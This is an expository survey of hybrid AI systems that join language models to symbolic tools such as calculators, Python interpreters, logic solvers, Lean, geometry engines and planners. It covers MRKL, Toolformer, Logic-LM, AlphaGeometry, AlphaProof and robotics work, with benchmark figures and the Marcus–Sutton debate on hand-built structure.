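Many systems built on language models pass exact calculation to a symbolic module such as a calculator, interpreter or solver. The network translates the problem into an expression, a program or a set of constraints, and the module computes the result. The module makes no arithmetic mistakes, but the answer can still be wrong if the network translates the problem incorrectly.

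### Ways to join a network and a symbolic program

In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished six kinds of system:

- Networks that take in and produce symbols, such as words, but compute with vectors. Ordinary language models are an example.
- Symbolic programs that call a network for help. The Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves and uses networks to evaluate positions.
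- Pipelines in which a network turns its input into symbols and a symbolic program reasons about them.
- Networks that learn from examples produced by a symbolic program, such as equations with their solutions.
- Networks with logical rules built into their structure.
- Networks that call a symbolic program while they work.

Most of the designs below either are pipelines or let the network call a program as it works. D'Avila Garcez (2025) uses a narrower definition of "neurosymbolic" in *Neurosymbolic AI*. Under this definition, an ordinary language model becomes part of a neurosymbolic system when a computer runs the programs it writes, but reading and writing symbols does not by itself make the model neurosymbolic.

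### From a word problem to an answer

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, give the example of a bakery that bakes 200 loaves. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. To find how many loaves the bakery has left, a model can write a short program:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 74. The model then writes that the bakery has 74 loaves left.

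The model can still make a mistake when it translates the problem. In the paper's example of an ordinary chain of thought, the model subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them and gets 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, so an interpreter would also have returned 62. The model can also fail to call the tool or copy the result wrongly. Bie and colleagues saw both errors in the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run programs.

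Let t be the probability that the model translates the problem correctly, c that it calls the tool, r that it copies the result correctly, and u that it gets the calculation right without the tool. If these are independent and a wrong translation never leads to the right answer, the accuracy of the whole system is

t × (c × r + (1 − c) × u).

With t = 0.95, c = 0.9, r = 0.99 and u = 0.4, accuracy is about 88%, compared with 38% if the model never calls the tool. Even with perfect tool use, accuracy can't exceed t, or 95% here.

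### MRKL and the calculator

An early hybrid came from AI21 Labs. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) argued that language models would get better at arithmetic but never be as reliable as a pocket calculator from the 1970s. Their router sends each input to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a database or the language model itself. They trained a model with seven billion weights to find the numbers and the operation in a question and pass them to a calculator.

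After training only on one-digit problems, the system correctly answered every addition problem in tests with up to nine digits, and at least 98% of multiplication problems at each length. Without a calculator, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 100% on two-digit sums to 9.3% on five-digit ones. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the calculator's contribution, but it shows how much easier it is to generalise to longer problems when the network only has to copy the digits.

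All the system's remaining errors came from passing the wrong numbers or operations to the calculator. The system no longer depended on familiar numbers, but its translation of problems into calculator inputs still depended on familiar wording, and some changes of wording caused many errors. A model trained on numbers written as digits got only 15.6% of problems right when the numbers were written as words. A model trained on single operations got 1% of problems right when they had the form "the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8".

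### Programs instead of single calculations

A model can write a whole solution as a program instead of sending a calculator one expression at a time. Gao and colleagues tested this with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, Codex got 65.6% right with a chain of thought and 72.0% when it wrote programs for an interpreter to run. When they replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 23.1% with a chain of thought but only to 61.2% with programs.

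In 16 of the 25 cases checked, the chain of thought was nearly identical for the original and the larger numbers, so Codex had usually worked out what to do and then got the arithmetic wrong. Accuracy also fell by about 11 points when Codex wrote programs, but arithmetic errors can't explain that drop, because Python handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones. Either Codex wrote worse programs, or some questions no longer made sense with such large numbers.

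The interpreter mattered much more than the program format. Codex solved only 23.2% of the GSM8K problems when it had to work out the results of its programs itself. The method also needs a model that writes code well. With an early version of GPT-3 that wrote code poorly, a chain of thought worked better than programs.

### Learning when to call a tool

Codex wrote programs because its prompt contained examples of them. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn for itself when a tool would help. They had GPT-J insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict. If L is the model's prediction error on the next few tokens, they kept a call when

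L without the result − L with the result ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold.

For example, in one text, 400 out of 1,400 participants, "or 29%", passed a test. The call 400 ÷ 1,400 returns 0.29, which makes "29%" easier to predict. Another text has 23% in brackets after a mention of 85 patients. Dividing 85 by 23 gives 3.70, which doesn't help to predict the rest of the sentence, so this call gets a low score.

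They then trained GPT-J on the text with the useful calls included. On three sets of word problems, they compared the resulting model with and without the ability to make calls:

| Word problems | Calls disabled | Calls enabled |
|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 14.8% | 40.4% |
| SVAMP | 6.3% | 29.4% |
| MAWPS | 15.0% | 44.0% |

This comparison isolates the tools' contribution because both columns use the same weights. The model used the calculator for 97.9% of the problems, but the researchers had made calls more likely by starting one whenever the token that opens a call was among the ten most probable, instead of only when it was the most probable. They also found that whether the model made a call often depended on the exact wording of the input.

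In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plug-ins that let ChatGPT call outside services. One connected it to Wolfram Alpha, a program that answers questions using formulas and a large collection of curated data. The company behind Wolfram Alpha demonstrated the plug-in with examples rather than by comparing the same model with and without it. That summer, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 original science and mathematics problems, letting it use either this plug-in or one that ran Python. They concluded that the plug-ins helped considerably, but that GPT-4 often had trouble formulating a problem so that the plug-in would return a useful answer.

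### Logic-LM and symbolic solvers

Some problems are easier to describe than to solve step by step. If five books stand on a shelf and the blue one is to the right of the yellow one, we can number the positions 1 to 5 from left to right and write blue > yellow. A constraint solver can then find every arrangement that fits this and the other clues. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used language models to translate problems into constraints or logical formulas and passed them to one of four solvers. If the solver could not read a translation, the system used the model's chain of thought instead.

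With GPT-4, the results on five sets of problems were:

| Problems | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (deductions about invented characters) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (deductions from facts and rules) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
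| AR-LSAT (law school admission questions) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

The average over the five sets rose from 69.6% to 74.5%. For the older GPT-3.5, it rose from 52.0% to 61.1%. On ProofWriter, the lead over chain of thought grew with the number of deductions a problem required, as we would expect if the solver prevents mistakes from accumulating.

PrOntoQA is the exception, because adding an exact solver made the system less accurate. The solver could run every translation but still got about 17% of the problems wrong, most likely because some formulas were valid but didn't match the text. GPT-4's chain of thought was almost always right, since solving these problems was easier than translating them.

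Pan and colleagues also tried sending the solver's error messages back to the model. On FOLIO, this increased the share of translations that the solver could run from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those translations fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can reveal a missing bracket, but not a translation that mixes up "above" and "below", as GPT-4's did in one problem.

### Cyc and a store of common sense

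A calculator doesn't supply common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the 1980s, is the most ambitious attempt to write down such knowledge for a computer. According to Lenat and Marcus's *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), it took about 2,000 person-years and contains tens of millions of hand-written assertions.

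For example, suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and we ask whether the person is smiling. Cyc can use the rules that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and that happy people smile. It combines these with a few others into an argument that the person is smiling, and can list every rule it used.

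Lenat and Marcus proposed that logic-based systems like Cyc should be used to check language models, and vice versa. We might distrust a language model's statement if no logical argument supports it, and distrust a logical conclusion if nothing like it appears in any human text. They did not test a combined system.

Cyc's rules are only usually true, so exact reasoning doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. If an argument depends on six independent rules that each hold 95% of the time, all six hold only 74% of the time. Cyc's general theorem prover was also too slow, so Cyc has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. The team switched the prover off after more than a million queries in a row had timed out.

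In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Barua, Das and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of writing human knowledge in logic by hand the "knowledge engineering bottleneck". Cyc also had little influence on other AI research. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) attributes this partly to Cyc being a closed system. Even with full access to Cyc, a language model would still have to translate each question into Cyc's formal language.

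### A router on a Raspberry Pi

A system can also choose the tool before the language model runs. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a router built for a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The router sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to exact programs, and only word problems to Phi-4-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights.

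The router first replaces each word and symbol in a question with one of 12 broad classes. "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads, then recognises this sequence as arithmetic. A learning algorithm built the automata by querying which sequences belonged to each category and correcting its errors against 40 labelled examples.

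They tested the system on 100 new questions, 25 of each kind. The strongest alternative, Program-of-Thought, had the same language model write a Python program for every question:

| | Router | Program-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 96% |
| Algebra | 100% | 88% |
| Logic | 100% | 16% |
| Word problems | 93.3% | 88% |
| Overall | 98.3% | 72.0% |

Logic problems account for 21 points of the 26-point gap in overall scores. The router had a ready-made logic engine, while Program-of-Thought had to express each set of rules in Python. The comparison therefore shows the value of having the right solver more than that of the router.

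The score also depends on how many tokens the model can write. With 512 tokens per word problem, the system took more than two minutes on each. With a limit of 30, it got only 12% of the word problems and 78.0% of all questions right.

In another comparison, Phi-4-mini had the same programs for exact computation but chose among them itself, and it scored 58.7%. On logic questions it often failed to call the logic engine, and on algebra it wrote calls in the wrong format. The router made no such mistakes, but the test was easy for it because the kinds of question looked very different. A set of hand-written rules also sorted all 100 correctly.

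An earlier version with those hand-written rules got 99 of the 100 questions right. In the one it missed, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The model subtracted 40 from the 100 cannoli Allan then had, so it calculated that he bought 60 corns and ended up with 240 items. The expected answer, 200, follows if he bought 40 fewer corns than the 60 cannoli he had just bought. Sadhu and colleagues explain the expected answer by comparing the corn with the original 40 cannoli, but under that reading Allan buys no corn and has 180 items. A calculator would do the arithmetic correctly for all three readings.

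### Calculating on a network's hidden states

The systems above pass text between the network and the tool. *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025) instead takes the numbers directly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 17, halfway through the network, a small trained encoder turns the activations into a vector that represents the problem. An ordinary Python function computes the answer, and a decoder turns it back into activations that the remaining layers can use.

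The vector for 842 has the form

hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2,

where each word and digit stands for a vector and ⊛ is circular convolution, an operation that binds two vectors into one. With three coordinates, for example, binding (5, 2, 7) to (0, 1, 0) moves every number one place to the right and gives (7, 5, 2). Binding the result to (0, 0, 1) moves them back. The real vectors have 2,048 coordinates and their bindings are less simple, but the system can recover each digit in a similar way, by undoing the binding and finding the closest digit vector.

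When the model had to multiply numbers below 1,000 and give the last three digits of the product, its accuracy rose from 1.1% to 95.6%, compared with 25.3% using a chain of thought. The encoder misread each digit less than 2% of the time, but a problem can have six digits. If errors were independent, a 1% error rate per digit would leave about 94% of six-digit problems without a misreading.

The researchers left addition out of the training to see whether the method would interfere with other tasks. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 100.0% to 98.2%, probably because the system sometimes treated an addition problem as a kind it had been trained on.

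The result also helps locate Llama's difficulty with multiplication. A simple encoder could read the numbers from layer 17 almost perfectly, so the network had represented the problem accurately. It lacked a reliable way to compute the product in its remaining layers.

### Code execution in commercial models

Tool use is now standard in commercial systems. OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers a code interpreter in July 2023, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now write and run programs while answering. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o3, released in full in April 2025, to use tools when they would help. When someone asks such a system to multiply two long numbers, a Python program may compute the answer without the user noticing.

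Besides calculating, a system that runs programs can open and change files and act on other computers. d'Avila Garcez traces safety concerns about AI agents to the unintended consequences of running code whose meaning nobody has formally specified.

The main difficulty for research on what networks learn is that a score may not show whether the network or a tool did the calculation. If a chatbot multiplies two 20-digit numbers correctly, the network may have worked through the steps in its chain of thought, or it may have written one line of Python. Researchers need to report whether tools were available, and ideally test the same model with and without them, as Schick and colleagues did. The difference can be large, as it was for Codex and for later models that could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi but not list all the moves.

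How well a model writes programs may also depend on how closely they resemble its training examples. Gao and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names in their example programs with random characters and removed the comments. These changes don't affect how Python runs a program, but on two kinds of problem they made Codex less accurate than it was with an ordinary chain of thought. Codex was trained mostly on code with meaningful names, and apparently relied on them to connect the program to the question.

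## Hybrids in which a symbolic system checks, plans or searches

In another kind of hybrid, the network generates candidates and a symbolic module accepts them, rejects them or determines what to try next. Suppose we want two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The network generates pairs, and a short program multiplies the numbers in each pair until it finds 83 × 97. If each pair is correct with probability q, independently of the others, this takes 1/q attempts on average. With q = 0.05, the average is 20 attempts, and the final answer is always right even though 95% of the candidates are wrong.

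Checking can't help if the network never makes a valid suggestion. The number 8,053 is prime, so the program would reject every pair. Checking also can't correct a wrongly stated goal. If we forget to write "greater than 1", the program will accept 1 × 8,051.

The checker has to be exact as well. If it wrongly accepts a fraction f of the incorrect suggestions, an accepted answer is right with probability

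q / (q + (1 − q)f).

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones (f = 0.01). If 5% of the network's answers are correct (q = 0.05), 84% of the accepted answers are correct, but if only 0.1% are correct (q = 0.001), that share falls to 9%. A small error rate in the checker therefore matters most on hard problems, where the network is rarely right. This is a good reason to judge difficult proofs with a proof checker rather than a second language model.

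### AlphaGeometry

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that joins a small language model to a symbolic engine for geometry. Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry proceeds as follows:

1. The engine applies its rules to the known facts until it proves the goal or finds nothing new. Here it gets stuck.
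2. The language model suggests an extra point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again. It now knows that BD = DC and AB = AC, and both halves of the triangle share the side AD. The two halves therefore have equal angles, which proves the goal.

On harder problems the system repeats this for up to 16 rounds and keeps the 512 most promising sets of extra points. The language model can produce a useless point, but it can't introduce a false step, because the engine makes all the deductions. Some of these are algebraic, such as deriving b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d.

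The language model learned from problems that the engine had produced. The researchers generated nearly a billion random diagrams, let the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used points that did not appear in the theorem's statement, and these became examples of useful extra points. The process used no human proofs and produced 100 million theorems, nine million of which required at least one extra point.

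The test consisted of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. People had translated them into the system's formal language.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with extra points from human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

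The engine accounts for more than half of the solved problems, and the trained network adds another 11. But later work casts doubt on whether a network is necessary. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a fully symbolic system, based on an older algebraic method, that solved four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a symbolic engine solved 25 of the 30 problems by adding points at random, and 28 with hand-made rules for choosing them. The rules may have been particularly suited to these well-known problems, but the system also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 contests, each within 20 seconds. In this narrow field, a fast checker can make up for much worse suggestions than those AlphaGeometry's network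 learned to make.

### AlphaProof and Lean

Most areas of mathematics have no engine that can deduce so much by itself. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which works in Lean instead. Lean displays what remains to be proved, and AlphaProof responds with a tactic, a short command that carries out part of the proof. If the goal is "P and Q", for example, one tactic splits it into two goals, P and Q. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't work.

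In AlphaProof, a transformer with three billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof is left. A search program uses both to decide which partial proofs to continue. Training deducts one point for each tactic, but when a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. Splitting a goal into two branches of four steps each therefore loses fewer points than splitting it into branches of one and seven steps. This encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

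The network first trained on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning required many more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

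When AlphaProof is given one of the hardest problems, it also generates many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before returning to the original. On past IMO problems outside geometry, it solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 58.3% with an average of 500 chip-days per problem, which is 360,000 times as much computing.

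In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of that year's six IMO problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved three of the other five, including one that only five contestants had solved, and had two to three days of extra training on each. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, which was silver standard and one point short of gold. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 can solve 84% of the contest's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 54% for the original AlphaGeometry.

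Experts had translated the five problems into Lean by hand. Lean's checks, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits with "completely eliminating" hallucinations, guarantee only that a proof is valid for the Lean statement. If a translator leaves out a condition, AlphaProof may produce a valid proof of a different theorem.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, a language model rewrites part of a program, a computer runs and scores the new version, and the best versions go into the prompt for the next round. A score gives more guidance than a yes or no because the search can build on partly successful programs. AlexNot searches for programs in a similar way, but without a language model.

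One of FunSearch's results concerns an extended version of the card game Set. Each card in the game has four properties, such as colour and shape, each with three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if every property is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection without a set has 20 cards. For cards with eight properties, the largest known collection had 496 cards until FunSearch produced a program that builds one with 512. A computer can easily check that none of the 22 million groups of three cards in this collection is a set.

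AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, from 1969. The result is new and exact, although the language models' individual suggestions were often useless. The approach works only when a program can measure success and the score measures what people want.

### Planning with and without a validator

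A planning problem specifies a starting situation, a goal and the actions available. For example, a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London and can only drive between connected cities. Kambhampati has long argued that language models can't plan reliably but can suggest plans for other programs to check. In his LLM-Modulo design, a validator checks whether each action in the model's plan is possible when it is due to happen and whether the plan reaches the goal, then returns any errors to the model.

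In Kambhampati's 2024 tests, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking tasks and 70% of delivery tasks within 15 rounds of this feedback. When the researchers disguised the block-stacking tasks with misleading names, GPT-4 solved only about 10%. The validator was just as accurate on these tasks, but GPT-4 rarely produced a valid plan.

Reasoning models have since become much better at planning on their own. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new tasks to solve without tools or feedback and used a validator only to score the finished plans. They also replaced every name with a random string to test how much the models relied on familiar words.

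| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. With random names, Gemini often still recognised four of the eight kinds of task from their structure, so it may have remembered similar tasks from training. But it lost seven tasks across the four kinds it recognised and seven across the other four, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

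These results contradict the claim that language models can't plan, at least for tasks of this kind. Classical planners are still useful, though. The planners ran on one processor core and often needed only seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Gemini also did much worse than the best planner on some kinds of task. For example, it solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the planner solved 31.

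A symbolic program can also rule out impossible actions while a model is still generating its plan. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, constrained this way, did substantially better than larger models that chose actions directly from images.

### A faster prover for syllogisms

A network can also speed up a symbolic program that would eventually find the answer on its own. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2026), Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki built such a system for syllogisms, arguments such as "all preac are verde, all verde are usni, so all preac are usni". The invented words prevent the network from relying on what it knows about real things. A typical problem has 40 premises, most of them irrelevant, and the symbolic prover can waste a lot of time combining the wrong ones.

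The network predicts which premises the proof needs, and the prover tries those first. If it finds no proof, it starts again with all the premises, so a bad prediction slows the prover down but can't make it produce a false proof or miss a valid one. The prover typically needed about 500,000 steps alone and about 250 with the network.

The researchers also tested the networks on proofs of lengths missing from the training data. When they left out the shortest proofs, GPT-4o mini's accuracy at choosing premises for such proofs fell from 98% to 76%. The pⁿ rule can't explain this drop, because shorter proofs offer fewer opportunities for error. The drop suggests that the network depended on the lengths it was trained on. When they left out the longest proofs instead, its accuracy on those proofs stayed about the same. Even with the network trained without the shortest proofs, the hybrid needed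 only about 500 steps.

This guarantee holds because syllogisms are simple enough for the prover to try every possibility. In more general mathematics, a prover may search forever without finding a proof.

### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a hybrid with a purely neural robot model on the Tower of Hanoi, using blocks and a simulated robot arm. The neural model, π0, turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In the hybrid, a symbolic planner chooses the moves and small networks carry them out.

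The hybrid solved the puzzle with three blocks in 95% of attempts, while π0 solved it in 34%. With four blocks, which neither had practised, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and π0 failed in all of them. The hybrid had trained on 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, while π0 had trained on 300 longer demonstrations. Training the hybrid used about one-eightieth of the energy used to train π0.

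Marcus argues in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that this vindicates Shojaee and colleagues' finding that reasoning models collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. But the three-block result is weak evidence about reasoning. π0 completed a single move 87% of the time, and the hybrid 99%. Over the seven moves that three blocks require, the pⁿ rule predicts success rates of 38% and 93%, close to the measured rates. The researchers found that π0 failed mainly because it didn't grasp or place blocks accurately. A second version of π0 that received the correct plan one step at a time solved no puzzles. GPT-5, given pictures of the start and the goal, wrote an optimal plan 84% of the time.

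In the four-block puzzle, the correct first move is to the middle, but π0 tended to move the block to the right, as in the three-block puzzle. It seems to have repeated a familiar sequence instead of adapting to the new situation. The second version made the same mistake even though its instructions were correct, so a planner can't help if the network doesn't follow the plan.

The whole comparison took place in simulation. *NS-VLA* (2026) tested a different hybrid on a real robot arm. This hybrid breaks each instruction into a sequence of simple actions, and it succeeded in 60% of 100 trials, compared with 40% for a neural model.

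### Logic built into training

In the systems above, the symbolic module works alongside a network that has already been through training. Other researchers have made logical rules part of the training itself. DeepProbLog, introduced in 2018, can learn to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. If the sum is 3, it calculates how probable that sum is according to the network:

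p₀q₃ + p₁q₂ + p₂q₁ + p₃q₀,

where p₀ is the probability that the first digit is 0, q₃ the probability that the second is 3, and so on. Training adjusts the network to make this total larger, so the network can learn to recognise digits that nobody has labelled individually.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) contrast this use of probabilities with Logic Tensor Networks, which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A rule such as "all cats are animals" also has a degree of truth, and the network is trained to raise it.

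These methods have been hard to scale, partly because the number of possible readings grows tenfold with each extra digit. The training signal is also weak. If the sum is 8, the network gets the same credit for reading 3 and 5 as for reading 4 and 4. *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in Scallop, another system of this type. Scallop identified plants by passing descriptions of a leaf's edge, shape and texture to a program, and it learned descriptions that led to the right plant even when they were inaccurate. In a sample of leaves that Scallop identified correctly but a general model did not, most people disagreed with its descriptions of the edge and shape.

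General models have also made this kind of training less necessary. Stein and colleagues prompted existing models to describe the input and passed the descriptions to an ordinary program. On two of the four tasks they plotted, the largest models did better than Scallop without extra training, and on the other two the gap narrowed as models got larger.

### The dispute over hand-built structure

Marcus argues that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at exact reasoning, so AI systems need symbolic modules. He and Belle count code interpreters as a neurosymbolic method. In their view, developers don't always acknowledge this, so people credit language models with reasoning that partly comes from tools. By the same argument, coding agents are already hybrids, because they run the programs they write, read the error messages and try again. But Marcus considers hybrids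 "not a panacea", and describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as impressive but prone to many mistakes.

The best-known opposing argument comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that as computing power grows, general methods based on search and learning repeatedly overtake AI systems that researchers have built around human knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that relied much more on computation overtook early ones based on human strategy. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Sutton maintained in 2025 that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

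AlphaProof fits both arguments. It depends on Lean and on a library of human-written mathematics, as Marcus would expect, but it learned its strategies by search and reinforcement learning on millions of problems, as Sutton recommends. Marcus and Sutton disagree most clearly about systems in which people write down how to solve a problem, and much less about ones in which people only specify what counts as a solution. In geometry, hand-made rules for choosing points outperformed AlphaGeometry's learned ones, which is a challenge for Sutton. Marcus has to explain how general training raised language models' planning performance from zero to the level of specialised planners within a few years.

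Hand-built structure can also reduce how much training data a system needs, which matters most when examples are scarce. In the Scientific American article, reprinted from Nature, AI researcher Jiayuan Mao says a purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to answer questions about objects in images with 99% accuracy. A system that combined a neural network with symbolic reasoning needed a tenth as many examples, and reached 92% with a hundredth as many. Sutton's argument is about the long run, so it doesn't rule out this benefit for a robot that has to learn from a few demonstrations today.

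### The Olympiad as a test

A year after AlphaProof's silver-standard result, Google's Gemini Deep Think and a language model from OpenAI reached gold standard at the 2025 IMO without Lean, according to the blog post *AlphaProof at the IMO*. Both read the problems in ordinary language, wrote their proofs in prose and kept to the contest's time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points.

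A model can therefore write proofs at this level without a symbolic module to check its steps, which is strong evidence against the claim that networks need one for difficult reasoning. The results don't show that prose works better than Lean, because the systems were a year apart and faced different problems. The 2025 models may also have benefited from automatic checkers during training, which the companies have not fully described.

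Without a proof checker, somebody has to read the proof to check it. Human graders can do this for five Olympiad solutions, but they could not read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in any reasonable time.

### Whether "hybrid" still marks a distinction

If a hybrid is any system that joins a neural network to a symbolic module, nearly every major chatbot is now one, because it can run code. Calling a system a hybrid then explains little about how it works. Belle and Marcus acknowledge in a footnote that a Python interpreter may not count as neurosymbolic in the same sense as a logic solver, but leave the question open.

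Hybrids differ in what the symbolic module contributes and what its approval guarantees. A chatbot may use Python for one multiplication and do everything else with its network, while AlphaGeometry can't complete a proof without its symbolic engine. A coding agent depends on its tests, but they cover only some of the possible inputs, so a sorting program can pass a thousand tests and still fail on an empty list. A Lean-checked proof that the program sorts every list would rule out that failure.
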